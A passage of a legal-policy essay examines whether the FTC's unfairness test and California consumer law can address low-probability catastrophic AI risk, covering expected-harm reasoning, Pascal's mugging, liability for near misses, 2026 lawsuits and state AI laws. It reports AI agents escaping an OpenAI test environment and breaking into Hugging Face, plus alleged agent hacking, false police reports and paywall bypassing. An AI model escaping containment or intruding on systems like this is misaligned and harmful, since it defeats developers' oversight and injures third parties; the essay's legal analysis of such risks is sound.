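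As in the earlier example of a million deaths, a probability floor would admit the separate risks and exclude the shared one unless the floor were very low.

At odds of one in a billion, the argument is weak even if the test sets no minimum probability. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, somewhat less than federal agencies now assume, the expected 0.34 deaths come to $3.4 million, less than half of what Orkin took from its customers. At one in a trillion, the figure is $3,400, which is too little to call substantial. So if the Commission counts only people who are now alive, the expected injury stops being substantial when the probability is low enough.

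The strongest reason to treat a shared risk more severely is that the Commission could not learn from the harm in time to prevent more of it. If an AI product killed people one by one, the agency could step in after the first few deaths, but it could not do so after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that AI systems are safe, as a record without accidents would be for a new tractor. Even after 100 equally dangerous releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be about 3%. The next system will probably be more capable than the earlier ones, so its risk may be higher.

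### Pascal's mugging

Very large stakes cause a more general problem for expected harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named it "Pascal's mugging", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote a short dialogue about it with that title. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance he gives the mugger of keeping the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

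Someone who wanted the Commission to act could do much the same by describing a worse outcome each time the agency doubted the last one. Extreme stakes can also keep the Commission from considering any other harm. Suppose that hospital records prove that one AI product kills 200 people through bad medical advice, and somebody guesses that another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American. The second has the higher expected harm, 340 deaths, so the Commission would rank it above the proven danger even though it can barely estimate the probability. If the guess is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the true figure could be 0.34 or 340,000.

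The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for ignoring probabilities below some threshold. His own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, which would rule out the mugger's claim but have little effect on an argument about AI, because even a probability of one in a billion is two million times larger. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the day, a risk such a man disregards. All the expert medians above also exceed Buffon's threshold.

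Thresholds of this kind are known to miss large risks made up of many small ones. A 1% risk of disaster may consist of 1,000 different routes to it, each with a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Someone who considers the routes one at a time will ignore them all. The Commission could avoid this by applying its threshold to the combined probability of everything that might go wrong with a practice. That wouldn't help if 1,000 companies each added a risk of 1 in 100,000, since each could truthfully say that its own share was negligible.

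Section 5(n) may also limit how much harm the argument can count. The statute concerns injury to *consumers*, a word that is hard to apply to people who will never exist, so a court would probably count only people now alive. Writers on extinction often include the trillions of people who might otherwise have been born, and with numbers that large, almost any probability is enough.

The simplest reply is that a 1% or 5% risk is far more probable than the mugger keeping his promise. People reasonably buy fire insurance against much smaller risks. This is a good reply for AI as a whole, but it may not be for a single company.

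### Fat tails

Ignoring small probabilities leaves out some expected harm, and how much depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Suppose a practice has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. An accident ten times as deadly is one-fifth as likely in the "fat tail" below and one-twentieth as likely in the "thin tail".

| Deaths | Chance, fat tail | Expected deaths | Chance, thin tail | Expected deaths |
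|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 400 | 0.025% | 25 |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 800 | 0.00125% | 12.5 |
| 10 million | 0.016% | 1,600 | 0.00006% | 6.3 |
| 100 million | 0.0032% | 3,200 | 0.000003% | 3.1 |

An agency that ignored every row with a probability below 0.1% would miss about a quarter of the expected deaths in the thin tail, but almost 90% of those in the fat tail.

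The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that people have too little experience of extreme warming to be confident that the worst outcomes are very improbable. He showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that this happens only under special conditions. The expected harm from AI is finite because the number of people who could be harmed is finite, but a few very unlikely outcomes may still account for most of it, as in Weitzman's analysis.

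A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would be about 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50 people, but the experts on the 2026 panel thought it only about 12 times less likely by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 62 times less likely if it is slow. The comparison is rough, because an event could meet the lower threshold through financial damage alone. But if the estimates are even approximately right, catastrophes on the larger scale account for nearly all the expected deaths.

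The same answers suggest a better way for the Commission to plead a case. Experts think a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is more likely than not. If the Commission could connect such a disaster to a company's conduct, the harm would satisfy even a strict probability floor. The Commission could then count less likely, catastrophic outcomes when it weighed the injury against the benefits. A developer would object that Congress told the Commission to weigh the injury that is *likely*, not every worse injury that might accompany it. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, and no court has decided the point.

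### Working backwards from the cost

Richard Posner (2004), then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to extinction risks despite the uncertainty. One example was a Long Island particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He valued the loss at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost would be $60 million a year, which one could weigh against the experiments' scientific value.

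Posner suggested doing the calculation in reverse when nobody knows the probability. Dividing the cost of a precaution by the loss it might prevent gives the reduction in probability at which the precaution breaks even. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million people would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion.

| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| An extra round of safety tests | $34 million | 1 in 100 million |
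| A delayed release | $34 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Giving up a technology | $34 trillion | 1 in 100 |

This makes the disagreement easier to handle, because people who differ by a factor of a thousand about the danger may still agree that a round of tests lowers it by more than 1 in 100 million. The method stops being believable in the last row, because the $10 million figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and a nation cannot spend more than a year's output on every 1% risk it faces.

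Cass Sunstein (2007), a law professor, reached similar conclusions in *Worst-Case Scenarios* with less reliance on numbers. Under his "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", regulators should take the expected harm of a catastrophe seriously even when the catastrophe is very unlikely, and should pay for an extra margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities at all, it may be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein adds that the precaution should not be ruinously expensive or create comparable dangers.

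Both proposals could help the FTC choose a remedy, but neither overcomes the requirement that injury be "likely". Sunstein's advice about unknown probabilities is almost the opposite of Section 5(n), under which the Commission loses if it cannot show that injury is likely enough.

### One developer's share of the risk

None of the forecasters estimated how much risk a single company adds. The relevant number is the chance of catastrophe if the company goes ahead, minus the chance if it doesn't.

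Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 8.6%, so each developer adds nearly one percentage point. But if the customers and engineers of the developer that stopped move to the other nine, which then build the same systems, the total may hardly change. It might even rise if the developer that stopped was the most careful.

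Amodei defends Anthropic on roughly these grounds. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, he describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build the technology responsibly and so raises the standard for its rivals. He argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Critics reply that a company at the frontier also makes its rivals hurry. To say whether Anthropic raised or lowered the risk, the Commission would have to decide which effect is larger, and it has no obvious way to measure either effect.

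*Neovi* provides a partial answer. The Ninth Circuit rejected the company's defence that the thieves could have done the same damage without it. But those thieves had already used Qchex, so the court could connect the company to an actual injury. A developer whose product merely encourages a rival to hurry is in a different position. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strong liability for AI developers, writes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that holding the first developer responsible for such a race would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

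A small share of a large risk could still be a large expected harm. If one company's withdrawal lowered the total risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 34,000 lives in the United States. But that is a probability of 1 in 10,000, which would fail a floor of even 1%. This is the most serious obstacle to a case against a single developer, because the estimates high enough to satisfy a floor are for all of AI, and nobody knows how much of that risk each company contributes.

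The FTC could avoid some of this difficulty by writing a rule for the whole industry. It would then compare a world in which every American developer takes a precaution with one in which none does. Foreign developers outside its reach would still add to the risk.

### Benefits in the same sum

If the Commission may count remote harms, a developer can fairly ask it to count remote benefits. Amodei followed his 25% estimate with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". AI might also help prevent a natural pandemic. A one-in-a-million chance of saving all 340 million residents would cancel a one-in-a-million chance of killing them, and the evidence for both probabilities would be equally poor.

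Supporters of the argument need it most when the odds of catastrophe are tiny, but at those odds AI's ordinary benefits may be enough to defeat it. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI-assisted medical research prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 30,000 people a year, nearly 90 times the 340 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, it would take more than a century of such savings to offset the 3.4 million expected deaths.

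The comparison changes if the Commission challenges something narrower than the whole technology. Ohlhausen argued in the Apple case that the agency should count only the benefits of the practice at issue, which was the missing notice, rather than the benefits of the iPhone. On that view, a developer that released a model without testing whether it could help make a biological weapon could count only what customers gained from a cheaper or earlier release, rather than all the model's benefits, such as the diseases it might cure. If the tests would have taken a month, the gain from earlier release would be one month of the model's benefits.

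A month's delay could still lead to deaths, and the developer should be free to prove it. But it would need the same quality of evidence that it demands from the Commission, so it couldn't dismiss catastrophe as speculative and also rely on cures that nobody has found.

### People who never used the product

The claim that consumers cannot avoid the injury is the easiest to defend. The farmers in Harvester could have left the fuel cap alone, but refusing to use an AI system does not protect a person from a pandemic that somebody else creates with it.

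However, the people least able to protect themselves may also have the weakest claim to be "consumers". Someone who has never bought or used an AI product would be a bystander to the catastrophe. A developer could argue that Congress wrote Section 5(n) to protect people in their dealings with business, and left explosions and epidemics to other laws.

The Commission has not required victims to be customers of the company it sues. The people whose addresses Westby forged had never dealt with him. Thieves drew Qchex checks on the accounts of people who may never have heard of the site, and the phone owners in Kochava's data had not bought anything from Kochava. But all of these people were injured through a consumer service they were using, such as email, a bank account or an app. An epidemic could kill people who were not using any such service.

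A court could count bystanders as consumers because nearly everyone buys goods and services, and the statute doesn't specify from whom. It could also exclude them on the ground that this reading makes "consumers" mean "people". The Commission could reduce the problem by concentrating on the developer's own users and on the customers of hospitals, banks and power companies that an AI system might disable.

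### Liability for near misses

Liability law faces a related problem, because courts normally award damages after the harm has happened. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil calls some risks uninsurable and gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $10 trillion, so a company worth $500 billion could pay no more than 5% of it. Once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

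Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in these scenarios. He proposes charging for them in advance by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would combine this with strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities.

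Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $5 million of damage. If failures of this kind have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading instead to a $10 trillion disaster, the expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion, and a jury could add that to the $5 million. That probability is as uncertain as any in the argument about Section 5, but the jury would at least have an actual failure to examine and would know who caused it.

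The FTC cannot copy the remedy of punitive damages, because Congress did not authorise it to collect them for unfair practices. It could still copy the timing and act after an AI system has caused a smaller harm. If a system damaged a hospital, the hospital's losses would satisfy the injury clause, so the Commission would not have to prove that injury is likely. It could then order the developer to fix the weakness that led to the damage. The fix might also lower the chance of a catastrophe, but a court could uphold the order without deciding how likely one is.

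This approach fails if the catastrophe comes without warning. Weil acknowledges in the Institute for Law & AI post that punitive damages work poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents first. If a system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, neither a jury nor the Commission would have a near miss to act on.

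## Consumer-law challenges to AI developers and statutes that define catastrophe

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was arguably the kind of near miss Weil wants juries to examine. Several plaintiffs have since asked courts to restrain AI development, mostly under state consumer law. An earlier attempt to use Section 5 against a leading AI model could not rely on such an incident.

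### The 2023 complaint about GPT-4

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a research group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, filed a complaint with the FTC. The group argued that the release was unfair and deceptive, and that GPT-4 was biased and a risk to privacy and public safety. It asked the Commission to investigate, halt further commercial releases and require independent assessments.

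The Center took much of its evidence on public safety from OpenAI. In a "system card" published with the model, the company listed risks including disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons. The Center argued that OpenAI released the model despite knowing about these dangers.

Such an admission is good evidence that a company knew of a danger, but it is not good evidence of how likely the danger is. In May 2023 Judge Winmill dismissed the first Kochava complaint because the Commission had not shown how probable the alleged harms were. The Center's claims about public safety had the same weakness, although a group asking for an investigation needs less evidence than an agency suing in court.

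In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The Commission asked mainly about privacy, data security and false statements that might damage people's reputations, all much closer to its usual work than weapons. It brought no public charges.

The Center could do little about that, because only the Commission can enforce Section 5, and it need not act on a complaint. Private groups that want a judge to decide have to sue under another law.

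### The Commission's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. In September it confirmed that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the risks their technology might pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. An unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop* said the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make top executives testify.

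The *Rytr* reversal has not stopped the current Commission from investigating AI safety. Curi reports that Ferguson, who had called ignorance about AI a reason to hold back, has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. But an investigation does not commit the Commission to a particular reading of "likely".

The request for marketing materials suggests that the Commission is considering deception as well as unfairness. If a company falsely told customers that it tested its models under strict control, the Commission could charge it with deception without showing that a catastrophe was likely, because Section 5(n) limits only unfairness. But a deception order might stop the company making the claim without making its models any safer.

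### The suit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026 the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California law in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the request as an order to halt further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

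The plaintiffs challenge five practices, which the blog post Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
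- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* devotes much of its opening to the industry's own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Amodei's 25% estimate, Elon Musk's remark about "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms capable of permanently destroying humanity. A more recent example is Anthropic's warning, in a securities filing of 10 November, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

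Having made these statements, the companies can hardly claim that their critics invented the risk of catastrophe. But the statements are weaker evidence about any one company's products. Altman wrote one of the quoted passages in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei's figure covers AI from every developer. The insurance warning concerns the possible size of a loss, not its probability.

The plaintiffs also allege harm that has already occurred. They say OpenAI did not discover the July attack until days later. They also allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Other agents allegedly sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. According to the complaint, the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of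 cyberattacks and similar events.

The case has barely begun. Bot Mutiny found that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published five days later, mentions no further step in court.

### Whether the suit alleges unlawful or unfair conduct

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. Under the "unlawful" branch, the plaintiff shows that the business broke some other law and seeks a remedy under the Unfair Competition Law. Under the "unfair" branch, a practice can be illegal even if no other law forbids it.

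The nonprofits appear to rely on the unlawful branch. They call the five practices unlawful and say the companies broke the law against public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. The plaintiffs follow that definition closely, since ABC News reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. None of the news accounts describes a separate unfairness claim, though California plaintiffs often plead both.

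This choice lets the plaintiffs avoid Section 5(n) and the dispute over "likely", but they still face a weighing of harms against benefits. A public nuisance must be both substantial and unreasonable, and judges decide what is unreasonable partly by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social value of the conduct.

Nuisance claims over uncertain dangers can be hard to win. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), a family sued over power lines next to their home because they feared the electromagnetic fields could cause cancer. The California Supreme Court ruled against them, largely because the state's utilities regulator had studied the question and found no proven hazard, so a verdict for the family would have interfered with the regulator's policy. The AI plaintiffs have better evidence of harm, at least for hacking, and no regulator has made a comparable finding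 about advanced AI.

Plaintiffs can bring consumer-law challenges before a disaster happens, because a California judge may issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But courts have traditionally wanted more than a bare possibility of harm before stopping a nuisance that hasn't happened yet.

### California's competing tests of unfairness

If the nonprofits also argued that the practices were unfair, they would first have to persuade the judge that a particular test applies. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court criticised the older definitions of "unfair" as too vague and adopted a stricter one for disputes between competitors. It expressly did not address consumer cases, and lower courts have disagreed ever since about which test applies to them. The state supreme court noted the disagreement in 2020 but did not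 resolve it.

Some courts borrow the federal test. In *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006), an uninsured driver objected when collectors for an insurer demanded payment for an accident. The court of appeal applied the same three conditions as Section 5(n). The driver lost, partly because anyone can avoid such a demand by buying insurance.

Other courts use the older balancing test, in which a judge weighs the gravity of the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. In some versions, the judge also considers whether the practice is immoral or unscrupulous, the factor the FTC gave up in 1980. Still other courts require the plaintiff to connect the practice to a policy in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation.

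The choice of test could matter a great deal for a remote catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected harm of 100 deaths. Under the balancing test, a judge could weigh those 100 expected deaths directly against the value of the release, much as under Hand's formula. Under the *Camacho* test, the judge would first have to decide whether an injury that will probably never happen is substantial. Federal decisions, an obvious source of guidance, have not settled the question.

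The balancing test is therefore more favorable to the nonprofits at the start of the case. It may help them less at the end, because it also lets the companies count the benefits of every use of their products. A judge who found the harm and the benefits equally uncertain would have little reason to favor either side.

### Lost money or property

California voters restricted these suits in 2004 by requiring a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. A person who merely fears an AI catastrophe does not meet this requirement. The voters wanted to stop lawyers from suing small businesses on behalf of people who had never dealt with those businesses.

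The nonprofits say that the threats from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The court held that an organisation has standing to sue if it spends resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, not counting the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

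This may help the AI plaintiffs more than the ordinary meaning of "lost money" would. Their loss is money they have already spent, even if the catastrophe they fear never happens. They still have to show that the defendants' practices caused the spending, and an advocacy group founded to campaign about AI would presumably have spent some of the money anyway.

Meeting this requirement only gets the plaintiffs a hearing, as it did for the towns that feared a wildfire in Montana. The judge can accept that Public Citizen lost staff time and still find the danger too remote to justify an injunction.

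### Present harm and the catastrophic tail

The suit relies on present harm for its claims about hacking and on low-probability catastrophic harm for much of the remedy. Two of the five challenged practices, deploying systems that hack and deploying systems that escape control, resemble incidents that have already occurred. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence depend mainly on what future systems might do. The fifth claim, about deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, depends on low-probability catastrophic harm by definition.

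Even the July attack does not fully fit a claim about *deployment*. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, so the failure happened during testing. The attack supports an order about how companies contain and monitor models under development at least as well as it supports an order about what they release.

An order that required stronger containment, constant monitoring and quick notice to victims would address the known incidents without anyone having to decide whether AI might destroy humanity. To justify stopping all new models, the plaintiffs would have to show that no lesser order would work. They allege that the companies do not understand their own systems and have no reliable way to control them. If that is true, an order to control the systems better may be worthless. But the plaintiffs' order would also block any new model that would reduce the harm from hacking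 because it is more reliable than the one it replaces.

By suing five of the leading developers together, the nonprofits weaken each developer's defence that it adds little risk because a rival would build the same system anyway. They don't eliminate that defence, because Chinese developers and any American companies outside the suit could continue. Also, evidence that OpenAI's test environment is unsafe does not prove that Meta's is.

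### The states' narrower claims

California's own case focuses on the July attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had removed or omitted safeguards from the models it was testing, and that the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state also sues under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, and it seeks civil penalties, which the nonprofits cannot. A public prosecutor need not show lost money or property.

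Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and plays down talk of rogue machines. His argument resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Neovi*, where the fraud was a predictable result of a carelessly designed system. It is safer than the nonprofits' argument because Hugging Face is an actual victim, and the state can ask for better testing without having to prove anything about the risk of extinction.

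The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary order against new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. The Florida court may have to interpret Section 5, because the state's legislature has told judges to give "great weight" to the FTC's and federal courts' readings of it.

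Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their allegations concern present harms, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). But some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would reverse the usual burden of proof, since Section 5(n) requires the Commission to show that injury is likely.

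If a chatbot injures someone by giving a teenager dangerous advice, a court can order the company to fix it, but that injury is poor evidence about what happens when an AI system improves itself.

AI developers can also be sued for agreeing to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users from two states have sued four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, claiming that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" broke antitrust law. Companies would face much less legal risk if they slowed down because of a court order or statute rather than an agreement with rivals.

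### How legislatures define a catastrophe

Legislators can choose a threshold, which judges and commissioners have been reluctant to do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

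The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

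New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban on deployment and brought the law close to California's. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

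| | California SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Wording on probability | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Do not deploy a model with such a risk | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
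| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both legislatures define the size of a catastrophe with exact numbers but give no number for its probability. "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" presumably excludes negligible risks, but a developer cannot tell from either word whether a 1 in 10,000 chance counts. The legislatures were free to set a minimum probability, but they left much the same gap as the FTC did with "significant".

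If the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage are equivalent, each death or injury is worth about $20 million, twice the $10 million per death in the earlier examples. The two figures may be this close by coincidence, since legislators tend to choose round numbers.

California's "single incident" requirement, designed for shared disasters, also differs from the FTC's approach. The FTC's unfairness cases mostly concern separate injuries, which the Commission can add up under footnote 12. If an AI system helped with ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people, the Commission could count all 400 deaths, but none of the attacks would meet California's threshold.

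Vague wording on probability matters less when the duty is mild. A developer that is unsure whether a risk is material can include it in a published assessment with little burden. Vague wording would matter much more under a ban on deployment like the one New York first passed. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 replaced its controls with disclosure. Judges in the federal cases followed a similar pattern, accepting lower probabilities for a duty to study a danger than for a duty to stop it.

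### State laws as evidence of public policy

Section 5(n) lets the Commission use established public policies only as supporting evidence, so SB 53 and RAISE could help a case against an AI developer but would not be enough to win it.

In its 1980 Statement, the FTC set a demanding standard for when a policy counts as established. The policy should appear in a formal source, such as a statute or a court decision, and should be widely shared rather than "the isolated decision of a single state or a single court." As an example of a widely shared policy, the commissioners cited the law in 49 states that required creditors to refund any money left over after they resold repossessed cars and the debts were paid. Carmakers had kept that money.

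SB 53 and RAISE are formal enough, and they come from two states rather than one. California and New York also have about a sixth of the country's population, and several leading developers have their headquarters in California. But two recent laws, one of which has not yet taken effect, are far fewer than 49. The federal government has also resisted state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The commissioners warned in 1980 that public policies may conflict and recommended particular care when they do.

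The two laws also show that elected legislatures consider a mass-casualty AI incident plausible enough to prepare for, which helps the Commission answer a claim that the harm is entirely imaginary. They do not show that such an incident is likely, because legislators defined the risk so that companies would look for it and report on it, and made no finding about how often companies would find it.

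A developer could cite the laws in its defence. The commissioners wrote that if a statute affirmatively allows a practice, the agency should reconsider whether the practice is harmful overall. A company that publishes and follows its safety framework could argue that California examined the danger and decided that disclosure was enough. This argument is only moderately strong, because a law that requires disclosure doesn't necessarily approve everything a company discloses.

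The Commission's best response comes from another passage in the FTC letter. The commissioners thought it more important to identify and assess all relevant public policies when objective evidence of consumer injury is hard to obtain. An AI catastrophe is among the hardest injuries to observe in advance. Since 1994, however, the Commission has been unable to rely on policy alone, so it would still need separate evidence of likely injury.

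The laws could be more useful when the Commission weighs costs against benefits. If most large developers already publish a framework and report incidents, a company that refuses will struggle to argue that these precautions are too expensive.

### Whether the FTC is the right institution

The commissioners of 1980 might have wanted to leave the problem to someone else. In January 1977 the Commission had turned down a petition from Action on Smoking and Health and left aerosol propellants to the bodies already studying them. A note in the 1980 Statement also refers to a 1973 petition, which the Commission refused, asking it to subpoena complaints from cosmetics companies and pass them to the Food and Drug Administration.

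The Commission's refusal to act on aerosols worked out fairly well. It had deferred to other federal agencies that had the power to act, and they soon required warning labels and, in 1978, banned most uses of the propellants that damage the ozone layer.

No federal agency has comparable authority over advanced AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with developers' cooperation but cannot stop a release, and ABC News notes that Congress has not regulated the technology. The Commission's other reason for caution was that another agency may have primary jurisdiction over a health or safety matter. That reason therefore has less force here than it had for aerosols. It would apply more clearly to AI products that another agency already regulates, such as a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

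The FTC has long experience with data security and misleading claims, and could reasonably judge whether a company monitored its test environment. It has much less experience with biological weapons or with predicting how a more capable model will behave, and the lack of another regulator does not give it that expertise. The October subpoenas are a modest first step and a clear change from 1973, because they let the Commission collect evidence before it decides whether it or another body should act.

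A broad order would also face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity production away from coal. The Court was sceptical because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old and rarely used provision, and because Congress had declined to enact similar programmes.

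An FTC ban on developing more capable AI would look similar. It would affect one of the country's largest industries, and Congress has never clearly told the Commission to decide whether a technology endangers humanity. The Commission could reply that Section 5 is not an obscure provision and that Congress wrote "unfair" in general terms so that the agency could deal with new practices. That is a good argument for ordering one company to fix its security, as the Commission has done many times, but a poor one for stopping a whole line of research.

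The doctrine concerns federal agencies, so the nonprofits in San Francisco don't have to overcome it, but they face a milder version of the same objection. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California court of appeal let a trial judge decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim about nursing-home staffing, because deciding it would have meant doing a regulator's work. A judge asked to supervise the research of five AI companies may be reluctant for the same reason, although in the nursing-home case a state health department could already do that work.
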